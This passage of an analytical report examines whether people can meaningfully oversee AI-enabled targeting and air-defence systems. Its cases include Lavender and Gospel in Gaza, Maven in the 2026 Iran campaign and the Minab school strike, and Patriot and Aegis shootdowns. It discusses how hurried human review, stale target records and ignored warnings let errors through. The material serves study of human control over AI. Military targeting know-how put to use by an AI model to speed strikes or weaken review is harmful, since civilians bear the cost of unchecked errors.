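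Delaying an update can still be more dangerous than risking a new fault. Suppose that new jamming causes an air-defence system to miss 10 percent of attacking drones, and that an update would cut this to 4 percent. If 20 drones attack each day, holding the update for ten days lets 12 more through. A commander would be right to install it early unless the new version seemed likely to cause comparable harm, for example by firing at friendly aircraft. That risk is small if the only aircraft nearby are hostile drones, but near a civilian airport one such mistake could kill far more people than the 12 drones would.

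An early release can also come with limits. Crews could run an unvalidated version in approval mode wherever friendly or civilian aircraft are flying, keep the old version ready to reinstall, and record everything for the engineers. On the first day, they would need one short notice giving the version number, what has changed, and what nobody has tested yet. The last item is the easiest to write because it requires no test results. It is also the one the Patriot crews at Dhahran most needed, because nobody had tested the system for more than a few hours at a time.

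## What can people check when AI proposes targets in large numbers?

In planned strikes, the volume of proposals and the pace commanders ask for limit review time, not an incoming missile:

**time per proposal = number of reviewers × working time ÷ number of proposals**

As an illustration, these are the hours that a team would need to review 1,000 proposals.

| Time per proposal | Total review time | Eight-hour shifts |
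|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | under 6 hours | 1 |
| 10 minutes | about 167 hours | 21 |
| 4 hours | 4,000 hours | 500 |

Reviewing 1,000 targets for ten minutes each would take 21 people one eight-hour day, which is a small team for a military that can hit that many. Very short reviews of planned strikes are therefore mostly a staffing choice. Volume becomes a harder limit when a proper check takes hours or a senior officer must approve every target. A commander who personally approved 1,000 targets in 24 hours, without sleeping, would have 86 seconds for each.

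### Lavender and Gospel

Lavender, an AI system that scores and ranks people, reportedly marked tens of thousands in Gaza as suspects. Most public knowledge of how Israeli officers reviewed its output comes from one investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham. The Israeli outlets +972 and Local Call published it in April 2024 (Fortune, 2024).

According to the extract in Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check why the software had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, only to confirm that the person was male. Another told +972 that the check took "just a few seconds", according to Common Dreams.

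Checking that a target is male can catch only one kind of mistake. An opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) repeats +972's figure of 10 percent for Lavender's error rate. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 names are wrong and that ten of those belong to women. The check removes the ten and leaves 90 wrong names among 990, so the error rate falls only from 10 to about 9 percent. In this hypothetical case, reviewers reject a tenth of the wrong names. The students in the Australian vehicle experiments rejected nearly three-quarters of the wrong advice they received, but their task was far easier.

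The Israeli military confirms that its intelligence officers use AI, but says the output is only advisory and people make the key decisions. This only partly conflicts with +972's account, because an officer who spends 20 seconds on a name has still made the decision. The dispute is about how carefully officers decided, and records of how long they spent on each name and what share they rejected would do much to settle it. No such figures appear to be public. The 20-second figure comes from an anonymous source describing the early part of the war and is not a measured average.

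Gospel, also known by its Hebrew name Habsora, proposes buildings as targets. The Conversation cites an earlier +972 report that Gospel generates targets "almost automatically". Its reviewers need to know what a building is used for and who is inside now, which they cannot learn from a glance at a name. A third system, Where's Daddy?, reportedly alerts the military when someone whom Lavender has marked returns home, often to his family. Because he may leave again, reviewers are under real time pressure, and they also need to check who else is in the house.

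### Maven in the Iran campaign

The United States also used target-proposal software when it and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines surveillance, sensor data and intelligence on one display. Defense One describes Claude, Anthropic's language model, as one part of this larger system. Claude was used to scan and summarise documents quickly, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026).

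During planning, Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to sources cited in The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). Commanders can ask for a list of targets such as radar stations or missile batteries. After a strike, the system can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

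Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. The total reached 5,500 by 11 March. The Arms Control Association gives a White House count of more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Reviewing each target for ten minutes would have taken about 57 hours of work a day, which seven or eight people could do. But these figures count only the targets struck, and reviewers presumably also had to consider targets that were never struck.

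The United States had prepared plans and targets for a war with Iran over decades, so many of these targets were old, and a fast strike does not necessarily mean a fast review. Legal advisers review each target before a strike, and a commander, usually of three-star rank, approves it. Albergotti adds that reviewers would have looked at the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The volume of targets probably did the most harm at this final check. Three people familiar with the process told The Washington Post that older targets may not have received updated vetting, given the campaign's speed and scale.

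The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, keeps the database of potential targets. Every site has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its record current. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that the volume of targets could have overwhelmed the analysts who do this work. But CNN found that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to recheck outdated intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

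### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian counts of the dead range from 168 to 182, most of them children. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval compound and had once been part of it.

The site had changed long before the school was bombed. Satellite images examined by The Washington Post show a wall around the school from 2015, separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017. The New York Times (2026) dates the fence to between 2013 and 2016. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* found that the school had been visible online for years.

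A fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. If so, the missile worked properly and the mistake was in the choice of target. The White House rejects the mission's report. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, has testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. In May he said that the military's inquiry was nearly finished and had been "complex" because the school was on an active missile base (Stewart and Zengerle, 2026). The Pentagon had still not released its findings in late September.

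The explanation for the mistake is therefore based on unnamed officials and press reports of the inquiry. The best-supported part is that the target record was out of date. According to Just Security, the preliminary inquiry's reported core finding was outdated DIA target coding, and several news organisations have reported much the same.

Two further allegations are more specific and less certain:

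- An analyst noted in 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, but entered the remark in a tool that had no link to the target database. Later reviews of the site left the database unchanged. A letter from 25 senators, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), repeats these press reports with the caution "if accurate".
- Senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was badly out of date. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, attributes this to unnamed sources, two of whom said that the reason was "expediency" in the rush to supply targets.

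The role of AI is still unclear. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause, and Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compiled the target lists. A former official told The Washington Post that he would be surprised if the site was not already on a list. But planners added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, and the Post could not establish whether the school was one of them. Albergotti wrote in March that the early suspicion of AI had "turned out to be wrong", which was premature because the inquiry was unfinished. Even if the target did not come from Maven, the system may have ranked an old record and attached precise coordinates to it, which could make the record look more recently checked than it was.

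If the second allegation is true, lack of time to review targets on screen was not the main problem. The senators point out that the administration spent weeks planning the war. If rechecking each of the first day's 1,000 targets took two hours, fifty analysts working eight hours a day could have finished in five days.

What the inquiry learned may not have reached other reviewers either. Cohen reports that Central Command restricted the interviews with those involved to a handful of officers while it was still launching strikes. As of early July, leaders had also not ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. An American official told Cohen that the inquiry was meant to replace that stage. That may be a sound way to determine fault, but in March, reviewers clearing further targets needed a warning about stale records.

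### Is a human decision enough?

The Pentagon stresses that humans make the targeting decisions. Cooper said in March that AI helps staff sift huge amounts of data and reduces work that took hours or days to seconds, but that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises reporting by Bloomberg, cites officials who say that Maven does not independently select or remove targets.

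Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They could be right even if, as the Pentagon says, a person approved the strike on Minab. That approval was a safeguard only if the person could have discovered that the building was a school.

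Wes Bryant, who advised the Pentagon on targeting and civilian harm until 2025, told The Intercept (2026) that imagery and initial intelligence are "just the start" of checking a target. He also said the military commonly works from outdated imagery. The difficult part is therefore looking for evidence beyond the file, which a reviewer who only has time to read the file cannot do.

Faster software could also leave too little time to judge whether a strike is wise, according to Summers (2026) in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*. In British targeting, a legal adviser says whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. A lawful strike might still split a coalition or turn a local community against the force that had been helping it. No database entry can settle whether a strike is wise, and the policy adviser needs time to think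 about it even when every fact in the file is correct.

Experiments could show how well people judge AI-aided options under time pressure. In 2025 the US Air Force ran Experiment 3, a four-day trial in simulated combat. TechCentral.ie's *US Air Force tests combat applications of AI* (2025) reports that operators made target decisions faster and with less mental effort when they used AI. The Air Force also compared operators' own decisions with the AI's recommendations. The published account describes the strengths of the operators and the AI as complementary, but it gives no error rate for either and doesn't report whether operators could tell a good option from a bad one.

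Speed and lower workload are weak evidence of good judgement. With a transparent display, the Australian students worked faster and had a lower workload, but they still accepted about as much wrong advice as they did without it. A more useful trial would mix wrong recommendations, some based on old records, with right ones and report how many of the wrong ones operators rejected at each pace of work.

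### What to show in a short review

At 240 words a minute, a reviewer can read about 80 words in 20 seconds, so it matters what a summary includes. It could give the source of the information, its date, any evidence against the proposal, or an explanation of why the model made it.

Evidence against the proposal is probably the most valuable. A reviewer at Minab who had read "Analyst, 2019: may now be a school" would have had a specific reason to stop. Such evidence is also the hardest to supply, because someone has to look for it outside the target record. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative target database. If the software searches only connected databases, it may report "no conflicting evidence" when that evidence exists in a database it did not search.

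A date is much easier to show, and the most useful one is when someone last confirmed what a building was used for, shown with the evidence they relied on. Other dates can mislead. The Decoder also reports that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the wall, entrances and play area already existed. The age of the picture would then not explain the mistake, since either the label "naval facility" was older than the picture or someone had misread the picture. The date of the last review could have misled people even more, because reviewers reportedly looked at the site several times without correcting the record.

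The source matters mainly because it shows whether two pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose a screen lists a database entry, an analyst's summary and Maven's recommendation, all describing a building as military. If the summary and the recommendation both came from the database entry, they repeat it rather than confirm it, much as the Patriot crew's second IFF query repeated the first.

The model's reasons should probably come last. For Minab, a rationale such as "building in a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, listed as a military facility" would have sounded convincing and repeated the mistake. A language model's written reasons may also omit what drove its output. They are more useful as a list of claims to check when there is more time.

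A summary for a site like this could read: "Listed as naval building. Use last confirmed 11 years ago. One source. Analyst, 2019: may now be a school." The 11 years are invented for this example. A reviewer could read those 19 words in about five seconds, but resolving the doubt would take much longer, because somebody would have to get a new image, compare it with old ones and perhaps search for the school's website. A 20-second review can therefore identify a doubtful target but cannot resolve the doubt. It works only if the reviewer can send the target back without justifying the delay.

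No public experiment appears to have compared these four kinds of information with real targeting staff. Such an experiment would be fairly cheap, since reviewers could work through old cases whose outcomes the military already knows.

### Using AI to find doubtful targets

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake at Minab. Software can compare every new satellite image with older ones, and even an internet search might have turned up the school. In his account, staff already had computer vision for comparing images but would have used it only after a person noticed an anomaly. Running it on every target would remove the need for a person to notice one first.

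Summers takes a similar view of the whole process. He thinks Western militaries cannot keep their present form of human oversight at machine speed, and that they should redesign it with AI and agree in advance which judgements stay with people.

According to The Yeshiva World's summary, the military and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after Minab. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts determine whether a building is civilian. Central Command staff also draw on more public information and follow stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets.

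Using software to flag doubtful targets is appealing because reviewers can spend longer on those targets and still finish sooner. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, and the software flags 16 of those and 98 of the 980 correct ones. If reviewers spend an hour on each of the 114 flagged targets and 20 seconds on each of the others, the review takes about 119 hours. Giving every target ten minutes would take about 167 hours.

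In the example, four wrong targets still have no flag, and reviewers may take the missing flag as clearance. Six out of every seven flags are false alarms, so staff will be tempted to click past them, especially when a commander is waiting. Commanders reportedly clicked past the warnings about old intelligence, so a better detector might have changed nothing. A rule blocking any strike with an unresolved flag would help more, provided that a named officer had to record the reason for any exception.

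The checking software also needs evidence from outside the original record, or it will confirm the old label. The additional public information should help. But Maven cannot correct the authoritative databases, so a mistake it flags could reappear in the next list unless a person amends the record.

Early AI targeting offers little evidence that more AI means less harm. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined American operations in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven's image recognition in December 2017. He found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm, and he claims in his headline that harm increased. The military still classifies which strikes used Maven, so it is unclear whether the software caused the increase.

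Shabibi also describes the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men, and a third lost his right arm. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review. Maven may have correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection could not show the commander who was inside.

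Image recognition used this way adds possible targets, while the post-Minab changes are supposed to remove doubtful ones. A military that adopts both could make fewer mistakes per target and still make more in total. If it strikes 100 targets a day and 2 percent are wrong, it makes two mistakes a day. If it strikes ten times as many targets at half the error rate, it makes ten. At that pace, the error rate would have to fall by 90 percent to keep the number of wrong strikes the same, unless the campaign ended sooner or hit fewer targets overall.

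## Can preparation and records replace explanation during the fight?

People can learn most of what they need to know about a weapon before anyone fires it. Commanders can restrict where, when and at what it may shoot, instructors can train crews on its known mistakes, and officials can test it before they buy it. The operator then has to make only a short check during the engagement, which fits the time available much better than reading explanations. However, people can prepare only for situations they have thought of.

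Some writers call this arrangement "command" to distinguish it from "control". *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) defines meaningful human control as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene, and argues that it seems paradoxical to deploy an autonomous system and then restrict it to meet that requirement. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes that people write "advance control directives" before deploying an autonomous weapon, so that someone remains morally and legally responsible for what it does.

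### Limits on place, time and target

Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, gives one of the fullest defences of controlling weapons in advance. He borrows a distinction between the policy loop, in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the firing loop, in which the weapon carries them out. He argues that people can control a weapon well enough through the policy loop, even if nobody can intervene once it is on its way.

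Physical limits are the simplest way to restrict what a weapon can do. A drone with a range of five miles cannot attack a city 50 miles away, and one that carries a single grenade cannot bring down a tall building. Commanders can also choose where and when to use the weapon, and set it to switch off after a fixed time.

Wood gives the example of an anti-tank weapon that senses radar reflections, engine noise and ground vibrations. It can tell tanks from cars, but not from tractors or bulldozers. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farmland, or launch it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out.

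To see how much such limits can achieve, suppose the weapon searches an area for an hour, encounters ten tractors, and has a 5 percent chance of mistaking each one for a tank.

**chance of at least one mistake = 1 − (1 − chance of mistaking one tractor)ⁿ, where n is the number of tractors it meets**

With ten tractors, the chance is 40 percent. If the commander cuts the area to a quarter and the search to half an hour, the weapon meets about 1.25 tractors on average, and the chance falls to about 6 percent. This doesn't require a better classifier or any reading by the operator, but the weapon will probably find fewer tanks too.

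Limits work best when the weapon enforces them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two approaches in airliners. Airbus software stops pilots from flying outside safe limits, while Boeing's warns them but lets them override it. Both companies have good safety records. For a weapon that searches for targets, the Airbus approach seems better, because the software enforces the limit even if a hurried crew forgets it. A ship's captain under attack may need the Boeing approach, because an enforced limit could stop the ship from defending itself.

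All of this depends on knowing how the weapon fails. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, concede that users of an opaque system may not know which mistakes it could make, and so may be unable to set limits that prevent those mistakes. They conclude that anyone who lacks a minimal understanding of a system should not deploy it. The commander in the tractor example could choose a sensible hour only because a tester had found the confusion and someone had passed on the finding.

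### What Patriot and Aegis crews can set in advance

Kahn and colleagues compare the functions of two similar air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. The comparison shows how much settings and habits matter.

| What the software does | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks objects, while people identify them | manual identification | manual identification |
| Identifies tracks | three sets of rules that the crew can switch on separately or together: query IFF in a chosen area, assign an identity, remove false tracks | one automatic identification mode |
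| Picks out threats, while people fire | "Auto SM" rules | semi-automatic mode |
| Fires unless a person stops it | "Auto-Special" rules | automatic mode |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that Aegis and Patriot work very similarly. But the Aegis crew has finer settings. For example, it can have the software query IFF in one area while sailors still decide what each track is. Hawley, by contrast, describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all-or-nothing.

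Finer settings would not have prevented every mistake. The Patriot batteries that shot down the F/A-18 in 2003 were in an automatic mode restricted to ballistic missiles. The restriction did not protect the aircraft because radar interference had produced a track that looked like a ballistic missile.

The Army and Navy also used their systems differently. By 2002, Army guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, although the original guidance had advised against it. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify each track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues describe the Army as biased towards the system and the Navy towards the human.

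Navy training does not always favour caution. A 1991 Navy manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues warns that IFF equipment may be faulty, but tells sailors who are short of time and have no correct IFF reply that "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". Iran's procedures in 2020 had the opposite rule, requiring an operator who could not reach his coordination centre to hold fire. Choosing between these rules in advance probably matters more than any console setting, because crews are often short of information. The Navy's rule protects the ship and Iran's protects aircraft, so the better choice depends on how many friendly and civilian aircraft are nearby. Either rule helps only if crews follow it, and the Iranian operator did not follow his.

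Aegis ships have made serious mistakes too. Kahn and colleagues use USS Vincennes to show that sceptical crews can still misread correct data. They published their comparison in November 2024, a month before USS Gettysburg, another Aegis ship, shot down an American jet. Nobody can say which service has the better record without knowing how many friendly aircraft each system has tracked safely.

### Hawley's conditions and the training reforms

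Hawley sets three conditions for using a highly automated weapon prudently:

- Users accept that the system can be wrong, and learn from experience when they can trust it.
- Crews develop real expertise by practising "tough cases" that stretch their skill and understanding.
- Developers let requirements and designs change as they learn how people use the system, and do not leave most of the evaluation until the end.

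Hawley doubts that people can supervise such systems reliably, and calls this in many respects "an unreasonable performance expectation". People find it very hard to stay alert through long periods when nothing unusual happens. When something does go wrong, they are slow to notice it and work out what is happening. They also gradually lose skills they seldom use. Hawley writes that he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for this job.

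Hawley thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, and that operators who trust it too little could be overwhelmed. So his doubt is a reason to avoid relying on the operator as the main safeguard, not to switch off automatic modes.

After 2003, Patriot instructors put incidents like the shootdowns into exercises and taught crews how to query the system to confirm or reject its classifications. But the Army did not lengthen the training much, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became really proficient.

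The Army's researchers had asked for much more training. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) cites an estimate that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time effort, to become an entry-level expert in any complex activity. At ten hours a week, this would take an operator more than nine years. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that a few added scenarios could not make up for short courses and frequent moves.

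They also thought the Army was measuring the wrong thing, because a trainee can pass every separate task and still be "clueless" about how to fight the air battle. They recommended testing the whole job, with an expert coach who explains why each decision was good or bad. In much of the unit training they observed, crews played through scenarios without close supervision or useful feedback.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, wanted Patriot training to include "unbriefed surprises". Hawley and colleagues warn that re-creating the events of 2003 in exercises is not enough, because future crews will face different faults. After more than ten years of research prompted by the Vincennes shootdown, the Navy had similarly concluded that Aegis training should teach crews to adapt to ambiguous situations and to work as a team.

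Instructors could hold some faults back from training to test whether crews have learned to adapt. Suppose they have 20 kinds of fault, train crews on 15 and use the other five only in tests. If crews catch 80 percent of the familiar faults but only 40 percent of the new ones, they have mostly memorised the faults they practised. Results on the new faults would be a much better guide to performance in war than a pass rate on practised drills. Even so, Hawley considers it difficult to train in a simulator for extreme situations, which is when skilled intervention matters most.

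### Checklists

A checklist helps crews remember what they learned in training, and a one-page list costs almost nothing. The shootdowns suggest what belongs on it:

- Which mode is the weapon in, and what would make it fire?
- Are IFF and the data link working?
- Does a known aircraft appear where it should on the display?
- Which friendly or civilian aircraft are due?

The crew could read these questions in about 12 seconds, but answering them takes longer. To find out whether IFF works, someone has to query an aircraft they already know is friendly. The crew should therefore go through the list when a watch begins, after moving the weapon, and whenever a component fails. The Iranian unit that shot down flight 752 had six hours to compare an airliner with its position on the display.

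This list is based on past accidents, so it covers their faults better than those of future accidents. No public study appears to have tested such a checklist with weapon crews. People may also tick the boxes without checking, much as Patriot crews performed their drills by rote.

### Certification before purchase

Certification moves the check even earlier. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former Navy fighter pilot, argues that operators under time pressure make too many errors for their control to mean much. She proposes "meaningful human certification" at two points. A senior decision-maker would certify that a target is legitimate under stated conditions. Separately, engineers and the military would show that the weapon identifies and engages such targets better than people would.

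By this standard, she accepts the Tomahawk cruise missile for fixed, well-mapped targets but rejects weapons that use machine learning to recognise moving ones. Her example is an image classifier that misidentified a school bus and other vehicles when they appeared in unusual positions, which are common on a battlefield. Her test still makes sense, though her verdict on the technology may be out of date because image recognition has improved a great deal since 2019.

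The test requires many trials. Suppose people misidentify 5 percent of targets and a weapon misidentifies 2 percent. Testers would need nearly 600 trials of each to have an 80 percent chance of showing that the weapon is better, at the usual standard of statistical significance. They would have to repeat these trials for each kind of terrain and weather that affects the result, and repeat the weapon's trials when developers retrain it.

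Certifying the target can fail too. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away, but the CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates and the review process did not catch the error. The planners had far more time than any air-defence crew, and the weapon hit the place they had chosen. The strike on the school in Minab seems to have gone wrong in a similar way. Cummings admits that such mistakes happen, but values the clear line of accountability. She would also end American manufacturers' legal protection when their weapons cause accidents in battle, which would give them a stronger reason to test for rare failures.

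### Weapons that lose contact after launch

No display can help an operator whose weapon has stopped sending data, as many weapons normally do. As a pilot, Cummings would fire a radar-guided missile, wait until its own radar had locked on, and then turn away to avoid enemy fire. Other weapons send pictures back until impact, which gives the pilot a brief chance to redirect them, but Cummings doubts that people can use that chance well under such pressure.

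Some drones now do something similar with a camera. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and software keeps the drone heading for it if jamming cuts the radio link. The pilot can then no longer see whether the software is still following the same vehicle. A drone flying at 30 metres per second that loses its link 600 metres from the target takes 20 seconds to reach it. In that time, a lorry crossing the drone's path at 10 metres per second moves 200 metres, far enough to pass behind trees and come out next to a different lorry.

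The pilot or commander therefore has to decide before launch whether the drone should break off or attack the nearest similar-looking object if it loses track of the vehicle. Breaking off is much safer for bystanders and usually means losing only the drone. The crew should also know how long the software can keep following a partly hidden vehicle and how often it switched to the wrong one in tests.

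Jamming also lets the enemy decide when the operator loses the ability to intervene. If a weapon is launched in veto mode, the operator may no longer be able to veto the attack by the time it happens. Where jamming is likely, a commander should judge the weapon as if nobody could stop it after launch.

*Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) argues for prohibiting weapons that no person can override, but accepts some that a person supervises, under restrictive conditions. Wood replies that if only direct control counted, anti-tank mines, fire-and-forget missiles and even long-range artillery would be morally suspect. His comparison with artillery works fairly well for a drone that follows a marked vehicle for 20 seconds, but less well for one that searches for an hour, because a gunner who fires a shell knows roughly where it will land. Wood partly allows for this by asking for more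 extensive precautions as the distance and time to the target increase.

### Does a quick veto leave room for judgement?

Noel Sharkey would reject many of these arrangements because he distrusts hurried vetoes and wants a person to deliberate about each target. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist whom Wood counts among the sceptics, objects more broadly. She argues that people who have to work at a machine's pace become part of the system's operation and have little room for moral judgement, even if they are formally in charge.

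Several of the experiments on time pressure support both of them about the veto, and so does Hawley's experience with Patriot.

Wood could accept all of this, because he does not rely on the veto. He thinks the judgement that matters comes earlier, when someone chooses the area, the hour and the type of target. His main disagreement is with Sharkey, who says that deciding about a category, such as tanks in this valley tonight, cannot replace deciding about a particular vehicle. Wood answers that requiring a decision on each attack would rule out existing missile defences, which often have to act before a person could. His argument is strong for weapons that defend a ship but weak for a drone that hunts vehicles, where waiting for a person seldom leads to as many deaths.

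We can compare what each position offers when something unexpected happens. Suppose a commander launches the anti-tank weapon at 2 a.m. because farmers should be asleep. That night, shelling starts nearby, and families flee across the fields on their tractors.

The commander's limits fail because they depended on the fields being empty. A supervisor with a veto might save the families, but only if the link works and the picture is clear enough to show people on the tractors within a few seconds. A person who deliberated about each target, as Sharkey wants, would have more time to look but would also need a better picture, since the weapon's own sensors cannot tell a tractor from a tank. The planners of the embassy bombing had plenty of time and still misidentified the building.

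A different kind of limit could help here by stopping the weapon when conditions do not match the plan. If the commander expects four tanks and the weapon detects 15 heavy vehicles, it breaks off. Nobody has to predict why there are 15. An enemy could exploit the rule by adding decoys, and a real column of 15 tanks would escape. Missing such targets is often acceptable for a weapon on the attack. A ship defending itself against missiles cannot use the same rule, because it most needs to fire when there are more missiles than expected.

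### Can people learn to handle a system they cannot see into?

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) extends his comparison with dog handlers into a plan for a system's whole life. Its future operators take part while engineers train it, see which mistakes it makes, and try to trick or break it. In the field, they can refuse to use it if they judge it too dangerous. Afterwards, they help technicians find out what went wrong and have a say in any retraining.

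This would address some of the failures that led to the Patriot shootdowns. A crew member who had seen the software mistake aircraft for missiles would have gone to war knowing that it could. Trying to break a system is also better practice for surprises than repeating a drill. Wood thinks handlers would develop reliable "gut feelings" that they could use when they had no time to double-check data or explanations.

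The plan is weakest in unfamiliar conditions. Wood concedes that new environments will always be hard for these systems and that a good handler knows their behaviour there is uncertain. Before launch, that knowledge is a reason to hold the weapon back, but it helps much less once an unfamiliar object appears on the screen. In the tractor example, a handler would know that the weapon confuses tractors with tanks, but not that there were tractors in the field. Frequent updates would also make some of a handler's experience out of date. Wood also notes that networked systems, unlike dogs, can spread a mistake across many weapons.

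Wood and Rebera add that judgement is a limited resource, which tired or overloaded people use up. They advise leaving opaque systems switched off unless a commander would otherwise run out of judgement before making all the critical decisions. On an imaginary scale of remaining judgement from 100 to 0, a commander who has delegated tasks should end the day close to 0, because anything left over means the delegation was unnecessary.

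This rule works well against lazy delegation but is dangerous when something unexpected happens. A commander who plans to finish at 0 has nothing left if a new attack begins an hour before the watch ends. Keeping a reserve would be wiser, even if that means delegating some routine tasks early.

### What logs must record

After an engagement, investigators need to work out what the software did, what the crew could have known, and how the crew responded.

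| What to record | What it helps investigators find out |
|---|---|
| Sensor data | whether the object was what the software reported |
| Software version, settings and mode | which rules applied at the time |
| Each classification, its score and the inputs used | how the software treated the object, and when its label changed |
| An exact copy of the screen | what the crew could have seen |
| Button presses and voice messages | what the crew did and heard |
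| Times from one shared clock | what happened first |

The sensor data and the crew's words both matter. In the USS Vincennes case, investigators could find the crew's mistake about altitude only by comparing the two. A copy of the screen also shows how easy the correct figure was to find.

Precise timing matters more as engagements get shorter. The three-second tolerance in the flight 752 inquiry was good enough for that engagement, but with a Phalanx gun it could be too coarse to show whether the operator tried to stop the gun before or after it fired.

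Some systems' actions are harder to reconstruct. Wood and Rebera note that if software can rewrite its own program during operation, nobody can be certain afterwards which code was running. Militaries could require such a weapon to save a copy of its program at every change, or forbid changes during a mission. A ban is simpler, and Wood's case for advance control already assumes that a weapon does not learn while in use. A drone that explodes on impact also destroys its recorder. The launch station can keep the settings and everything it received before the link failed, but data from the last seconds may be lost.

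Even a perfect log does not prevent the mistake it records. The prospect of blame may deter people from knowingly taking a risk, such as skipping an alignment check, but it cannot deter an operator who sincerely believes that a missile is coming. The officer whose order led to the F/A-18 shootdown did not know it would make a launcher fire, so a possible reprimand could not have changed his order.

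Logs are more useful if people study them before an error kills someone. Suppose that one in 50 wrong classifications leads to a shootdown. A military that investigates only shootdowns misses 49 of every 50 errors. If it also reviews cases in which crews hesitated or rejected the software's advice, it can use the errors it finds in next month's training.

### The last few seconds

Even a well-prepared crew needs some information during the engagement, because only the display can show what is happening now. The accidents suggest four things it should always include: the mode, what the system will do next, any evidence that conflicts with its classification, and how to stop it. For example:

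"AUTO: fires at track 14 in 10 seconds. Target climbing. IFF faulty. Stop: red key."

An operator could read these 15 words in about four seconds, leaving a captain with 5 to 11 of the 9 to 15 seconds available to decide. The list is inferred from past accidents and would need testing with real crews, under realistic pressure and with some wrong classifications.

The display should always show the mode in the same place, so that the crew knows it before an alarm starts. It should also show the time and condition for the next action, because "ready" could mean that the weapon is waiting for an order or that it is about to fire. If the software's plan changes, the display has to make the change obvious, or the operator may apply a veto to the wrong track.

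Showing conflicting evidence is the hardest part of the display to design. There is room for only one or two facts, so designers have to decide in advance which ones matter most. A broken sensor should rank high, because it affects how the operator should interpret everything that depends on it. If the software finds no conflict, the screen should show which sources it checked, because it could miss a conflict when the data link is down.

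Too many warnings would defeat their purpose. In 2009, ice on an Air France airliner caused inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots then stalled the aircraft, and it crashed into the Atlantic. Kahn and colleagues cite an analysis that found the flurry of alerts had made it overwhelmingly difficult to recognise what was happening, even though one of them was a stall warning. A weapon's display could fail in the same way if it showed a conflict for half of all real missiles, because crews would soon learn to ignore it.

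Finally, the operator needs to know whether they can still stop the engagement. Patriot operators can abort an interceptor in flight, so they still have a chance to correct a mistake after launch. A display could show how many seconds remain to abort. It should also confirm that the command has taken effect, or an operator may press the key and turn to the next track without realising that the missile is still flying.
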